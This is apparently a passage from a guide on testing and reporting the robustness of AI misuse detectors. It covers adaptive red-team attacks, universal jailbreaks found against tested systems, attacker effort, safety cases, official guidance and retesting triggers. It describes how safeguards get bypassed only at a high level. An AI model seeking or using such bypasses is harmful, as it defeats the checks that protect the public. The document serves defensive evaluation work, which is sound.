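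Test results also apply only to the version of a detector that was tested. When Anthropic announced the first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, human red-teamers had spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused too many harmless requests, but the evidence for the more practical version came from synthetic tests. Anthropic later ran a public bounty on the classifiers, and participants found one universal jailbreak.

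### Preventing attacks and making them expensive

Adaptive tests have already ruled out strong security claims for several detectors, including HiddenDetect and GradSafe. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports finding universal jailbreaks for every complete system it had tested, with answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. According to NIST, the US standards agency, a proof by its researcher Apostol Vassilev in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026) shows that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against all adaptive prompts. The existence of a successful prompt doesn't determine how hard it is to find, though.

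The argument for an imperfect layer of defence is that it makes attackers work harder. AISI compared attacks for biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the first, and more than seven hours to develop a new one for the second. The attacker may also get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions under two attacks that can get past earlier classifiers. Accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

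A probe adds very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate text classifier with 4 billion parameters.

AISI's comparison involves only two systems, and it can't show how much of the extra time any single layer caused. The seven hours may also be needed only once, because if the jailbreak becomes public, the next person may need only minutes, as with AISI's first system. The benefit lasts only if the operator notices the new method and blocks it quickly. An operator can reasonably claim that a detector delays misuse if adaptive tests show that getting harmful help takes more effort with the detector on. No published test provides the evidence needed to claim that it prevents misuse.

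### Official guidance

Most official material on these tests is advice. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessment, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. It also recommends that outside organisations either gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's. These steps don't include a minimum detection rate or sample size.

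One way to organise the evidence is a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases this definition on a British defence standard. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how to use red-team results in such an argument. The developer estimates how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then models attackers' behaviour to estimate how much misuse that effort would deter. After release, the developer keeps measuring the risk and responds if it rises too far. The worked example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) allows one month for the response, but the paper describes that figure as an arbitrary placeholder. A real operator would have to show how quickly it can replace a detector.

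In the United States, NIST uses Vassilev's proof to argue for continuous monitoring and updating instead of a single round of testing. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes public competitions as a unique way to see how systems hold up under adversarial pressure. In May 2026, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* reported that NIST was still preparing more detailed guidance and expected to publish drafts on predictive AI and AI agents that year and final versions by 2027.

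Following AISI's or NIST's advice doesn't by itself establish that a company has met its legal duties. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, explains that the EU AI Act regulates both models and the systems built from them, through different mechanisms.

### What to report and when to test again

Wang and colleagues group guardrail measures under security, efficiency and utility. An operator deciding whether to rely on a detector also needs to know exactly what the evaluators tested and how hard they tried to break the detector.

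| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The harms and attackers considered, what happens after a flag, and the assumed costs of each error |
| Version | The model, detector, layers, token positions, thresholds, second stage and serving software |
| Harmless traffic | The source, dates and number of independent users; false alarms with a 95% interval, separately for ordinary, pseudo-malicious and long inputs |
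| Held-out sources | TPR and FPR for each source at the live threshold |
| Reworded and misspelt inputs | Average and worst-case TPR, the number of versions per request, the check on meaning, and the FPR for harmless inputs with the same changes |
| Adaptive attacks | Who attacked, what they knew, what feedback they got, and their attempts, hours and computing budget |
| Complete system | ASR with the detector off, the joint evasion rate with it on, and the best attack on each request |
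| Running costs | Added delay and memory, the share of traffic sent to a second stage, and reviewers' hours |
| Gaps | Languages, input types, harms and kinds of attack that nobody tested |

An operator should test again when any of these conditions applies:

- **The model changes.** Even a small round of fine-tuning can change the hidden states and gradients that the detector uses.
- **Another part of the system changes.** This includes the threshold, the second classifier, the chat template and the serving software.
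- **The traffic changes.** New languages, longer documents, tool output and new groups of users can all make the old threshold unsuitable, as GradSafe's threshold from synthetic conversations was for real ones.
- **The flag rate moves unexpectedly.** At a steady rate of 0.05%, a million independent prompts would give about 500 flags, and chance alone would rarely move that by more than 70. A fall needs investigation as much as a rise, because attackers may have found a way past the detector.
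- **Someone finds a new attack.** The operator should repeat the adaptive tests after a successful bypass, or after a relevant method becomes public, even if it was developed against another company's system.
- **The date for the next regular test arrives.** Attackers can improve while the system stays the same.
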